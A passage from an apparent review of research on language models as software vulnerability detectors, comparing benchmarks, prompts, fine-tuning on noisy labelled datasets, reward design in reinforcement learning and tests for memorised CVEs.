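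Familiarity may also produce false alarms. Ahmed and colleagues found that models reported too many errors of well-known types, namely null-pointer errors, uses after free and integer overflows. GPT-4.1, for example, warned that a pointer might be null although the code had checked it four lines earlier. Over-reporting one type of flaw raises recall for it, so recall means little without the false positive rate. Li, Xu and colleagues used the F1 score, which takes false alarms into account, and DeepSeek-R1 scored above 70% on two broad groups that include out-of-bounds access and integer overflow. A model can often work out these errors from sizes and limits in the code, if the prompt includes the relevant code, and that may matter more than how common the errors are.

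### The programming language

The most detailed recent comparison of languages comes from *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 95 CVEs in eight open-source projects, all credited to the company AISLE's AI scanner, and tested whether ten inexpensive models could find the flaws again in code from before the fixes. The models included GPT-5.6 luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers deliberately left out frontier models.

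All ten models ran in the same scaffold. For each CVE, it gave the model between one and seven files, including the main vulnerable one, but no description of the flaw. The files totalled a median of 911 lines per CVE. The scaffold put each report through three rounds of review and a final decision, and a larger model, GPT-5.6 terra, compared the surviving reports with the published CVE. A report counted only if it described the same code path, cause, conditions for an attack and consequences, which is a much stricter test than asking whether code is "vulnerable" or "safe".

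Each model made four passes over all 95 cases with background notes and four without. Over four passes, GPT-5.6 luna found 65 of the CVEs (68%), with or without the notes. The weakest model, Mistral Small 4, found 38 at best. The results with notes varied widely by language:

| Language | CVEs | Found by the median model | Found by the best model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
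| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

The languages had different kinds of flaws, with memory errors mostly in C and SQL injection in PHP, but that doesn't explain the gap. Authentication and authorisation flaws occurred in all three, and on average 8.1 of the ten models found each one in JavaScript, 5.8 in PHP and 3.0 in C.

The projects themselves are a more plausible explanation. The C cases come from OpenSSL, curl, GnuTLS and the Apache web server, which experts have examined for years, so the flaws that remain are likely to be subtle. The JavaScript cases all appear to come from one application, the task board WeKan. Models also found fewer flaws where there was more source code, even among the C cases alone. Simecek and colleagues suggest that a JavaScript or PHP file often shows where untrusted data enters, whereas the C flaws depend on state that builds up over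 many function calls. If they are right, much of the difficulty with C is the same as with CVE-2024-41010, where the evidence was outside the code shown to the model.

Other studies don't show the same ranking. Sovrano and colleagues found no significant difference between PHP, JavaScript, Python and Java. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (Shu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave a fine-tuned GPT-4o worked examples and tested it on seven languages. Its accuracy was highest on Go, at 81%, and lowest on Python, at 66%, with C in between. The study left out functions longer than 512 tokens, which may have removed much of what makes C difficult. The best model can also vary with the kind of software. *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (The News International, 2026) reports that none of the 11 models compared came first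 on all four benchmarks, which covered Android apps, connected devices and blockchain contracts.

HoF-Bench has important limits. The scaffold told the models which files to read, so they didn't have to search a repository. Every case contained a known flaw and nobody checked the models' other reports, so the test measures recall but not precision. An AI scanner had already found all the CVEs, so the test excludes any flaws that such scanners can't find. An AI judge decided what counted as a match, and no human audited its decisions. All the authors were employed by or affiliated with AISLE, which sells vulnerability scanners, though they have released their data and raw results so that others can check them.

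The researchers also acknowledge that they can't rule out contamination, because the CVEs are public. They don't list when each CVE was disclosed or when each model's training data ends, so readers can't check which CVEs a given model could have seen. OpenAI released GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B in August 2025, so neither can have memorised anything published later. They found up to 40 and 52 of the 95 CVEs, respectively. If most of the CVEs were disclosed after that date, which seems likely since the researchers call them recent, memorised advisories can't explain most of these two models' results. Newer models such as GPT-5.6 luna could have seen more of the advisories.

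### The wording of the prompt

*Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2025) uses a framework called VulnSage to compare four prompts on 593 vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel, Mozilla and Xen. It tests ten open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, including Code Llama, Qwen2.5-Coder and small versions of DeepSeek-R1. The plain prompt asked for "yes" or "no" and a CWE number. The chain-of-thought prompt took the model through six steps of analysis. "Think" asked the model to write out its reasoning under set headings, and "Think & Verify" also made it state its confidence and check each finding before answering.

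Compared with the chain-of-thought prompt, the extra verification in Think & Verify mostly made the models more decisive. The share of ambiguous answers, in which the model was unsure, asked for more information or ignored the required format, fell from 20.3% to 9.1%. Average accuracy over vulnerable and patched code rose from 49.9% to 57.8%, but ambiguous answers seem to have counted as wrong, so a model could gain simply by giving clear answers more often. Among the clear answers, about 63% were right with chain of thought and 64% with Think & Verify.

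Think & Verify's reported 22-point advantage over the plain prompt may also be overstated. The plain prompt averaged 36.7% on vulnerable code and 34.0% on patched code, and the second figure looks too low. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B called only 0.3% of the vulnerable samples vulnerable, so it was answering "no" almost every time and should have been right about nearly all the patched samples, yet its listed score on them is 49.9%. Most of the other models also score about half the expected level on patched code. The researchers may have divided by twice the correct number of samples. If so, the plain prompt's overall accuracy would be about 52%, and Think & Verify's advantage would shrink to roughly 6 points.

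Other studies disagree on whether step-by-step prompts improve detection. *QuiLL* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and three smaller models on only 15 vulnerabilities and their patches, and found that prompts which broke the task into steps improved detection by 6–10% on average. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of more than 2,000 Java test cases, and found that plain zero-shot prompts did better than prompts with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5 was the best of the 22 models, with an F1 score of 87%.

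These results may not conflict. Models such as GPT-5 already reason before they answer, so an instruction to think step by step adds little. The OWASP cases were also written as tests rather than taken from real projects like Linux, so they may need less investigation. Li, Xu and colleagues found that using five times as many reasoning tokens raised accuracy by only about 5%, while longer reasoning made models more cautious and lowered recall by about 10%.

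Adding information to the prompt seems more promising than changing its instructions, though neither of the following methods is strictly zero-shot. Safdar and colleagues searched a database of past CVEs for code similar to the function being analysed and added what they found to the prompt, which improved results by 4–22%. Zhu and colleagues turn past fixes into general rules instead. Their system used a fix in the messaging library libgadu to derive the rule that a program must check the host name on a server's certificate. It later added this rule to a prompt about the web filter e2guardian, and the model found that e2guardian also lacked this check.

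The background notes in HoF-Bench were a weaker form of help. A model wrote them before the search for flaws began, describing what the code did, where outside data entered and which parts of the system trusted each other. It could also run up to three narrow searches of the repository. Across all models and CVEs, the notes raised the number of successes from 493 to 514 out of 950, a difference of 2.2 percentage points that could easily be chance. The number of CVEs that every model missed fell from 16 to 11, so the notes may have helped with a few difficult cases. They also increased the number of distinct reports from 1,664 to 2,088, which means more work for whoever checks them. The notes probably added little because they came mostly from files the model was about to read anyway.

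### The number of attempts

A model's verdict can change from one run to the next. In HoF-Bench, models found on average 68% as many CVEs in one pass as in four, a difference of about 12 to 20 CVEs per model. When a model found a CVE in any pass, it missed the same CVE in at least one other pass 62% of the time. A single run can therefore make a model look much less capable than it is, and a small difference between two models may disappear in a repeat test.

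If a model has a probability p of finding a flaw on each pass, and the passes are independent, its chance of finding the flaw at least once in k passes is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p were 40% for all 95 CVEs, one pass would find about 38 of them and four passes about 83, a gain of 45. The real gains were less than half as large because the CVEs weren't equally difficult. Repetition helps most with flaws that a model finds only some of the time. With the background notes, each of the ten models found the same 21 CVEs at least once, and no model found 11 of the others on any pass.

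Repeated runs add little evidence when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel's Bluetooth code, CVE-2021-3640, where a function may use an object after another function has invalidated it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro called the code safe in all nine runs, three on its own, three inside the coding agent Codex and three inside Claude Code. It gave essentially the same reason each time, that the object must still be valid after the program released a lock. This is a single flaw, chosen to illustrate the problem.

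Using several models can uncover more vulnerabilities, since they don't all make the same mistakes. In HoF-Bench, one pass from each of the four leading models found an average of 68 CVEs, compared with 65 for four passes of GPT-5.6 luna. Twelve passes shared among three cheaper models found 70 and cost $66, while the four luna passes cost $128. The researchers chose these combinations after seeing the results, so the advantage might be smaller on new code.

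False alarms accumulate over repeated passes, as discoveries do. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of safe functions on each pass and its errors are independent, four passes will flag 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, of safe functions at least once. Real errors tend to repeat, so the increase is usually smaller. A scaffold can also review the reports and discard the weak ones. In HoF-Bench, three or four distinct reports per rediscovered CVE remained after four passes and the review. That is a manageable number for a human to check, but searching a whole repository would probably produce more.

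## Prompting a general model compared with training on labelled defects

On older benchmarks, small detectors fine-tuned on labelled code beat much larger prompted models, but it is unclear how much of that lead comes from recognising flaws. The labels are often wrong, and a detector can score well by learning patterns unrelated to flaws.

### From labelled code to a detector

UniXcoder, a code model with 125 million parameters, is a typical starting point. It turns a function into a list of numbers, h. Developers add a small layer, called a classification head, that converts h into an estimated probability that the function is vulnerable:

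p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

As in pre-training, the penalty is the negative log of the probability given to the correct answer, which is −log p if the label is "vulnerable" and −log(1 − p) if it is "safe". The calculation resembles that of a linear probe, but fine-tuning usually adjusts the model's own parameters as well as w and b, so the model can learn new ways of representing code.

The detector also learns how common flaws are in its training data, information that a prompted model does not get. If 97% of the labels are "safe", the detector can lower its average penalty by giving every function a small p before it has learned anything about code.

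Developers can also fine-tune a chat model to write "vulnerable" or "safe" after the code, or to write an analysis that ends in a verdict. Many use LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. This takes much less memory than training the whole model.

### Wrong labels and duplicates

Labelling hundreds of thousands of functions by hand would take too long, so most datasets take their labels from security fixes. If a fix changed a function, the old version is labelled vulnerable. Functions the fix left unchanged are labelled safe.

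The fix for CVE-2024-41010, the Linux flaw in which a boolean should have been a counter, shows how labelling can go wrong. The fix changed the field's type in a header file, along with functions such as `ingress_init`, whose old version just marks the entry as active. The usual rule would label `ingress_init` vulnerable because the fix changed it, although it looks correct on its own. The type definition that makes it wrong wouldn't be in the dataset, because it isn't a function.

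*DiverseVul* (2023) describes this error, in which a flaw spans several functions, and two others. A developer may change a harmless function to suit the fix, for example by passing it a new parameter, or may change something unrelated, such as spacing. In BigVul, a widely used dataset, only 25% of the "vulnerable" labels that the researchers checked were correct. Many of its commits from Chromium and Android didn't fix a vulnerability. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports that, of 100 "vulnerable" functions checked from each of three datasets, between 39% and 65% contained a security flaw.

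For some datasets, even finding the right commits is difficult. Devign's creators searched commit messages for security-related words. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) found that most of the commits selected by the automatic extractor for another dataset, D2A, weren't vulnerability fixes, often because the extractor had misinterpreted such words.

A common remedy is to use only commits that changed a single function, as PrimeVul does for some of its labels. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) describes the same filter. It removes a lot of noise, but it also removes flaws like CVE-2024-41010, so a detector trained on the remaining data sees few vulnerabilities that span several functions. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) introduces the VulSpot dataset, which keeps some commits that changed several functions and grades each label by confidence.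 A label gets high confidence if the commit changed only the labelled function or the CVE description names that function. It gets low confidence if the commit changed several functions in the file and only the commit message names the labelled one.

"Safe" labels can be wrong too. The patched zt-zip method would be labelled safe, although its path check has a gap. VulSpot marks fixed functions that a later CVE patches again, and warns that functions the fixing commit didn't change are only assumed to be safe. It also records where each safe example came from, because some are much easier to classify than others. The median fix changes only two statements in a function, while functions the commit didn't change may have nothing in common with the vulnerable one.

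Developers copy code between projects, and datasets reuse functions from other datasets, so the same function can end up in both the training and the test data. A detector can then classify the test copy correctly by memorising its label. Duplicates can also have conflicting labels. If one commit leaves a function unchanged and a later commit fixes a flaw in it, the same text may appear once as "safe" and once as "vulnerable". Ding and colleagues standardised the formatting of PrimeVul's functions before looking for identical ones, which catches copies with different spacing but not copies with renamed variables.

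### A detector that only counts

If a detector has learned to recognise flaws, it should beat one that can't read code. Weissberg and colleagues tested this on PrimeVul by training an ordinary classifier on 23 simple counts, including the number of loops, local variables, pointer operations and `goto` statements in a function. A program spent ten minutes choosing and training the classifier. They also fine-tuned five code models and prompted two general ones, and repeated each experiment ten times.

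| Detector | Method | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | Fine-tuned | 20.7% |
| 23 simple counts | Trained classifier | 20.3% |
| StarCoder 2, 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 5.3% |
| Random guessing | None | 4.4% |

All the scores are low partly because fewer than 3% of PrimeVul's functions are vulnerable. The difference between UniXcoder and the simple counts is well within the variation between runs. Using only the number of local variables gave more than 90% of the F1 score obtained with all 23 counts, probably because long, complicated functions are more likely to contain a flaw and to appear in a security fix.

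GPT-4o's score is weak evidence of how well prompting works today. It is an old model, and it was given isolated functions, often without the code needed to judge them. Weissberg and colleagues tested it on a sample of 2,000 functions, of which only around 50 would have been vulnerable. It also had no way to learn how rare the "vulnerable" label was, whereas the trained detectors did. This can't fully explain its low score, because GPT-4o also barely beat guessing on a measure that depends less on a detector's decision threshold. *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Ni, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also found that a trained detector did better than a prompted model, using a different dataset, MegaVul. LineVul, a small fine-tuned detector, had an F1 score of 19.5%, compared with 7.8% for ChatGPT with up to six worked examples in its prompt.

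Equal scores don't prove that UniXcoder also relies on counting, so Weissberg and colleagues looked for more evidence. They found that a simple formula could recover most of the counts from the fine-tuned models' internal numbers. Adding the counts to those numbers changed the F1 scores by less than 0.14 points on average, so the counts contained little that the models lacked. The models' verdicts also correlated with many of the counts.

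The last step was meant to show cause and effect. For each function, the researchers took the version before or after a neighbouring commit and measured how much the edit changed the model's prediction, Δy. They then estimated that change from the changes in the 23 counts alone, which gives Δs, and calculated how well the two agreed:

R² = 1 − Σ(Δy − Δs)² ÷ Σ(Δy − average Δy)²

An R² of 1 would mean that the counts fully explain the changes in the prediction, and an R² of 0 that they explain none of them. R² was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT and 0.25 for LineVul, which each have 125 million parameters. It was close to 0 for CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, which each have about 7 billion.

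This is weaker than a clean causal test because a real commit that adds a loop may also add or remove a flaw. A model that detected the flaw would change its prediction at the same time as the counts changed. Edits that altered the counts but not the program's behaviour would separate the effect of the counts from that of the flaw. Because the larger models scored no better, Weissberg and colleagues suspect that those models use other superficial features, but the experiment doesn't show that. The simple counts still matter as a baseline, because if a fine-tuned detector can't beat them, its F1 score is no evidence that it has learned what makes code vulnerable.

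### From a dataset's own test to BenchVul

Researchers usually train and test a detector on parts of the same dataset, so learning patterns that hold only in that dataset still raises its score. BenchVul, a test set from 2025, lets researchers measure how much of that score a detector keeps on other data. It contains 50 vulnerable functions and their 50 fixed versions for each of 25 dangerous weakness types. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote extra examples where real ones were scarce. Seven researchers checked a sample of 275 pairs and judged 92% of them correct.

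UniXcoder trained on BigVul had an accuracy of 0.776 on BigVul's own test data and 0.519 on BenchVul. (In another version of the evaluation, accuracy fell from 0.703 to 0.493.) Half of BenchVul's examples are vulnerable, so guessing would give 0.5. The detector scored close to that because it labelled almost everything vulnerable. It flagged 91% of the vulnerable functions and, by calculation from its accuracy, about 87% of the fixed ones.

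Better training data helped a lot. BenchVul's companion training set, TitanVul, was built by merging seven public sources, removing duplicates and having language models check whether each commit was a real security fix. UniXcoder trained on TitanVul reached only 0.584 on TitanVul's own test data but 0.767 on BenchVul. Trained on all the public datasets together, without this checking, it reached 0.647, so more data didn't make up for bad labels.

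Some of TitanVul's advantage may come from its similarity to BenchVul. The same team built both, and both favour flaws that a reader can understand from one function and its fix. Good labels also didn't help every model. CodeBERT trained on TitanVul classified nearly every function as safe, so it found only 2.4% of BenchVul's vulnerable functions and had an accuracy of 0.504.

### CWE-Trace and response bias

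*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same test, CWE-Trace. It contains 834 samples from the Linux kernel, with one vulnerable and one patched version for each of 417 CVEs. Two reviewers removed unrelated changes by hand. If a flaw involved several functions or a type definition, they kept those together, so the samples for CVE-2024-41010 include the type definition containing the boolean.

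The study prompted eight models: GPT-4.1-mini, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, CodeLlama 7B, StarCoder2 7B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-Coder 30B and a small 7B version of DeepSeek-R1. None was among the strongest models available when the study appeared in June 2026. A model could answer "vulnerable" or "safe", or decline to decide, and declining counted as a mistake.

To measure response bias, Zibaeirad and Vieira define a Directional Failure Index:

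DFI = accuracy on vulnerable code − accuracy on patched code

A model that always answers "vulnerable" scores +100 points, and one that always answers "safe" scores −100. A score of zero can mean perfect detection or coin-flipping, so the index is useful only alongside the average accuracy. Here are results for three of the models on CVEs from before 2025:

| Model and prompt | Right on vulnerable code | Right on patched code | Average | DFI |
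|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 96.1% | 4.5% | 50.3% | +91.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 93.6% | 49.7% | −87.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.2% | 10.5% | 49.4% | +77.7 |
| Mistral 7B, told which weakness type to look for | 20.1% | 73.9% | 47.0% | −53.8 |

The paper's own DFI values combine the results with and without a named weakness type, which gives +94.8 for DeepSeek-R1 and −85.5 for GPT-4.1-mini.

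DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96.1% of the vulnerable samples and 95.5% of the patched ones, and GPT-4.1-mini flagged about 6% of each, so their verdicts gave almost no indication of whether the flaw was present. Tested on vulnerable code alone, DeepSeek-R1 would still look excellent and GPT-4.1-mini useless.

The averages stay near 50% because changing how often a model answers "vulnerable" doesn't help it tell vulnerable code from patched code. Suppose a model gives every sample a suspicion score and answers "vulnerable" above some threshold. If it can't tell the two versions apart, the same share q of each will be above the threshold. Its accuracy is then q on vulnerable code and 1 − q on patched code, which always averages to one half, while the DFI is 2q − 1. Moving the threshold can therefore take the DFI from one extreme to the other without improving detection. Naming the weakness type seems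 to have had roughly the same effect on Mistral as moving its threshold.

### What fine-tuning changed

Zibaeirad and Vieira then used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on five datasets each, which gave 15 detectors. Llama's results, again for CVEs from before 2025, show the effect most clearly:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Right on vulnerable code | Right on patched code | Average |
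|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no fine-tuning | 31.2% | 68.2% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned on MegaVul | 22.0% | 77.7% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned on PrimeVul | 1.0% | 97.8% | 49% |
| Fine-tuned on VDISC | 90.4% | 7.3% | 49% |
| Fine-tuned on LineVul's data | 0.3% | 89.8% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on Devign | 0.0% | 4.1% | 2% |

Apart from the Devign version, which almost never gave a usable answer, training moved the threshold a long way and left the average at or below chance. The paper also argues that a model's original bias persists through fine-tuning. Llama trained on VDISC is a clear exception, since it went from mostly answering "safe" to mostly answering "vulnerable". DeepSeek-R1 may be another. The prompted version leaned heavily towards "vulnerable" and all five fine-tuned versions leaned towards "safe", but the comparison is uncertain because the prompted model was much smaller.

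Qwen3-4B appeared to gain the most. Its overall accuracy rose from 12% to between 40% and 50%, depending on the dataset, which is still about what random guessing would achieve. Most of the improvement came from learning to answer, as the model had given a clear verdict on only about a third of the samples before training.

Fine-tuning taught some models to name certain weakness types, but it could also damage that skill. The VDISC dataset has labels for five types, and training on it raised the share of exactly correct names for those types by 27 to 33 percentage points, though the test had only 15 samples of them. For other types, it made no difference or did slight harm. Training Llama on Devign, which has no type labels, lowered its accuracy by 49 percentage points on the 2025 samples, even when it only had to name the broad family of a flaw.

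### Training on the tested CVEs

About 60% of CWE-Trace's older CVEs also appear in at least one of the fine-tuning datasets. If the detectors had memorised them, fine-tuning should have helped more on those CVEs than on the rest, but it didn't do so consistently. Qwen3-4B trained on LineVul's data improved by 33.2 points on CVEs in its training data and by 36.0 points on the others. Llama did somewhat better on the CVEs it had trained on, but only because fine-tuning left those results almost unchanged and made the others worse.

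Zibaeirad and Vieira explain this mainly by what the training data contained for each CVE. For every function labelled vulnerable, about 51 were labelled safe under the same CVE number. Around 31% of the overlapping samples had the wrong weakness type. In all eight of the LineVul cases they checked, the vulnerable function was only in the data held back from training, so the model was trained only on safe code for that CVE. MegaVul often linked a CVE to a different function from the one in the test.

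They estimate that 84% of the overlapping samples gave the models nothing useful to memorise, but their counts don't support that figure. Of 281 samples, 88 had a wrong type and 49 came from LineVul's data, with 11 in both groups. That makes 126, or 45%, even if every LineVul sample had the same problem as the eight they checked. A model could also memorise that a function is vulnerable even if the type is wrong.

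The explanation is plausible for this experiment, but it covers only the data used for fine-tuning. It doesn't rule out that models memorise advisories and fixes during pre-training, when they may see the exact function many times. It is also hard to study memorisation in a detector that performs near chance, since it gets so little right for any reason. The result does show that finding a CVE number in the training data is weak evidence that a model has memorised the answer.

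### Rewarding the right explanation

The more recent *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) gives a better picture of what training can do. It also trained Qwen3-4B, but had the model write out an analysis and checked the cause it gave. The data paired vulnerable and patched versions of C and C++ functions, and included related types, variables and called functions. The newest tenth of the data, 985 pairs, was the test set.

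In the first stage, DeepSeek-R1-0528 analysed each training sample eight times without being told the answer. GPT-OSS-120B compared the analyses with the CVE description and the patch, and kept those that identified the right cause. Qwen3-4B then learned to imitate them. *VULPO* (2025), which describes a similar first stage, explains that without this stage a small model produces too few informative attempts for reinforcement learning to work.

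In the second stage, Qwen3-4B wrote several analyses of the same code, and each one received a reward r. The training program compared it with the others in the group:

A = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

It then made analyses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one analysis out of four received +1 and the others −1, its A would be about 1.7 and the others' about −0.6. If all four were wrong, every A would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that sample.

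The model's performance depended heavily on the reward. When the researchers rewarded only the correct label, the model ended up worse than after the first stage, because lucky guesses received the same reward as correct analyses. When they rewarded the correct weakness type, the model learned to call nearly everything safe, because that answer is right for every patched sample and much easier than naming a type. Rewarding the correct cause worked, and scoring the type, location and reasoning separately worked better.

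The final test counted a pair as correct only if the model found the target flaw, with the right cause, in the old version and didn't report it in the patched one. The first two result columns below follow from the study's figures for pairs:

| Model | Found the flaw in the vulnerable version | Reported the same flaw in the patched version | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 8.6% | 4.9% | 7.5% |
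| Qwen3-4B after the first stage | 17.3% | 5.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 26.0% | 10.0% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, prompted | 26.1% | 5.5% | 22.5% |

This improvement is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning only moves the threshold for reporting a flaw, even though the scoring is generous in one respect, because a patched sample still counts as correct if the model reports some other flaw in it. In the first stage, the share of flaws found doubled while false reports hardly rose. Reinforcement learning raised false reports, but the number of flaws found rose by more.

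Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, reached a similar conclusion with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on the original PrimeVul data gave poor results. Using only patched functions as safe examples let the model easily learn shortcuts, so they filtered the labels and added ordinary safe code. A version trained to give only the verdict did worse than the one trained to reason first, especially on weakness types missing from the training data. When they tried reinforcement learning with a reward for the label and type, the model leaned more towards answering "safe", much as in the experiment by Li, Yu and Wang.

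VulnLLM-R had a higher F1 score than OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, on a test set its developers had assembled. It also raised fewer false alarms in whole projects. In the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions when run in the same scaffold as VulnLLM-R. But Li, Yu and Wang later tested VulnLLM-R on their own pairs, and it got 5.1% right, less than Qwen3-4B without further training. They suggest this is because VulnLLM-R learned from analyses selected for naming the right weakness type, which can include some that give the wrong cause. Differences between the two tests may also contribute.

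Labelled defects thus seem to add little to a capable model if it learns only to repeat the labels. They can teach it to answer in the right format, expect a certain share of vulnerable code and name a few weakness types. They are more useful with a description of the flaw and its fix, which lets a developer reward correct analysis. The benefit is largest for small models, which a company can run on its own computers without sending its code elsewhere. In tests by Li, Yu and Wang, training brought a small model close to DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger prompted model, but not past it. The tests didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

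Training examples can also encourage memorisation. In one experiment, a teacher model received the CVE details and was asked to explain the flaw, a common way to produce such examples. Qwen3-4B, trained on these explanations, learned to cite CVE numbers and weakness types that had no basis in the code it was shown. Training on analyses written without the CVE details worked about three times as well.

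## Testing directly for memorised cases

Zibaeirad and Vieira found that models had no consistent advantage on CVEs that were in their fine-tuning data. Pre-training is harder to study because most developers don't publish the data. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of memorisation in models' output, for example by asking them to complete known code or by comparing their patches with the published fix. All of these tests can miss memorised cases, and some also flag cases that weren't memorised.

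### What can leak

Four kinds of material about a vulnerability can end up in training data, and they don't all give away the answer. For Heartbleed, they would be:

| Leaked material | Does it give away the answer? |
|---|---|
| The vulnerable code | Not by itself. The faulty heartbeat function was public for two years before anyone reported the flaw. |
| The fix | Yes, if the commit shows both versions and describes the flaw. The fixed code alone is a strong hint, because the old version lacks a check that the model has seen there. |
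| The advisory | Only if the model can match it to the code, which is easier when the text names a file or function. |
| The benchmark file with its labels | Yes, including any labels that are wrong. |

If the training data contains many copies of the vulnerable code with no warning attached, this might make a model more likely to call it safe. An evaluator could also use wrong labels in a benchmark file, because a model that agrees with known labelling mistakes more often than similar models do may have seen the file.

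Some benchmarks reveal their answers even to a model that hasn't seen them in training. The Juliet Test Suite is a public collection of more than 80,000 test cases. Korda and Evron (2026) point out in *OpenAnt* that its file names contain labels such as "CWE89_SQL_Injection", so a model that sees the name can identify the flaw without reading the code.

File names can also be used to test for leaked labels. In the OWASP Benchmark, they differ only by number, as in BenchmarkTest00171. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) gave three models only these names and asked which cases were vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%, about the same as guessing. The models had therefore probably not memorised a list of names and labels. The test didn't show them any code, so they could still have memorised which code was vulnerable.

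### How much a leak can add to a score

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model has memorised 30% of the cases in a test and finds 95% of those. It finds 40% of the rest. Its measured recall is then

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 40% = 56.5%

On new code of the same difficulty it would find only 40%, so the test overstates its recall by 16.5 percentage points. In general, if a share m of the cases is memorised, and the model finds a share a of those and b of the others, the inflation is

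m × (a − b)

The same leak therefore adds less to a better model's score. If the model found 90% of the other cases, memorising 30% of the test would add only 1.5 points.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a leak. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model, on three sets of labelled functions (Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul), keeping 20% of each for testing. They then trained more versions with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test functions added to the training data. Adding 20% raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost in proportion to the share added, roughly as the simple formula predicts.

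This was an unusually direct leak, because the detector trained for ten rounds on the test functions and their labels. A general model may train on a function once, without a label, among billions of documents. The experiment shows that leaked answers can inflate a score, but not how much they inflate the scores of general models.

Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues (2026), in *BenchGuard*, also found inflated results when training and test data from public vulnerability databases overlapped. The inflation disappeared on records that didn't overlap. This comparison is useful if the two groups are equally difficult, but famous flaws, which are more likely to be in the training data, may also be easier to recognise for other reasons.

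Evertz and colleagues also reviewed 72 papers on language models and security, published in 2023 and 2024 at eight leading conferences. They judged that data leakage was present in 15, partly present in 5 and likely in another 27, a total of 47 papers (65%). (A later passage says 57% without explaining the difference.) Only 10 of the 47 discussed the problem. But a paper could be rated "likely" just because its test data was public before the model's training cutoff, so many of these judgements show that a leak was possible, not that one occurred. Only 15 of the 72 papers were about vulnerability detection.

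### Asking a model to complete known code

A model that has memorised a text may be able to finish it. Evertz and colleagues tested this with 100 commit messages and 100 functions from PrimeVul. They gave each model the project name, the commit's identifier and the first half of the text, and asked for the rest. The seven models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, all old by late 2026 standards.

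None of the models reproduced a single message or function, even though the researchers accepted answers that shared only 75% of their words with the original. Developers often train chat models not to repeat their training data, so the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 complete commit messages to encourage it to repeat that data, but it still reproduced no messages or functions.

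Evertz and colleagues call this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely here. They also searched the web snapshots listed in the GPT-3 paper for pages from PrimeVul's repositories and found none. That search says little about the other models, which are much newer. Code collections such as The Stack v2 also take their source code from elsewhere. The completion test is better evidence, but only that these models hadn't memorised many of the texts nearly word for word. (Even then, a model able to reproduce 3% of them would fail on all 100 about one time in twenty.)

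A model needs to memorise far less to judge a function than to write out half of it. A verdict is one of two words, while half a function may be hundreds of tokens. A detection test also gives the model a stronger cue, because it shows the whole function, including the faulty lines. A model might therefore connect a function with "vulnerable" or "missing bounds check" without being able to reproduce the code.

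The model may also have learned the answer from text with different wording. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested completion on Qwen2.5-Math, which was already known to be contaminated with two sets of maths problems. They gave it the first 40% of each question and let it try 16 times. It got 39.8% right on one set in the original wording and 17.6% on a paraphrased version, compared with 38.6% and 19.1% on the other set. This problem is especially likely with vulnerabilities, since advisories, blog posts and database entries describe the same flaw in many ways.

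### Asking about a CVE number

A simpler test is to give a model a CVE number and ask what the flaw is. Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025), in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, did this for 500 serious CVEs from 2016 to 2025. They used three open models, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.2 3B, with and without the official database entry in the prompt.

They then examined the models' hidden states to estimate where each answer came from. If the numbers representing part of an answer were a combination of those representing the prompt, the researchers attributed that part to the prompt because it added nothing new. For one CVE, they attributed 61% of the answer to the database entry, 13% to the question and 26% to the model's own knowledge. They concluded that the models' knowledge of CVE numbers came more from general patterns than from memorised entries.

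That seems plausible for models of this size, but it doesn't show whether they had memorised the flaws. CVE numbers are arbitrary, and nothing in "CVE-2018-1002201" suggests a zip library, so a model may be able to describe Zip Slip in detail and still fail the question. It could also give a vague answer that happens to fit, because many CVE descriptions are similar.

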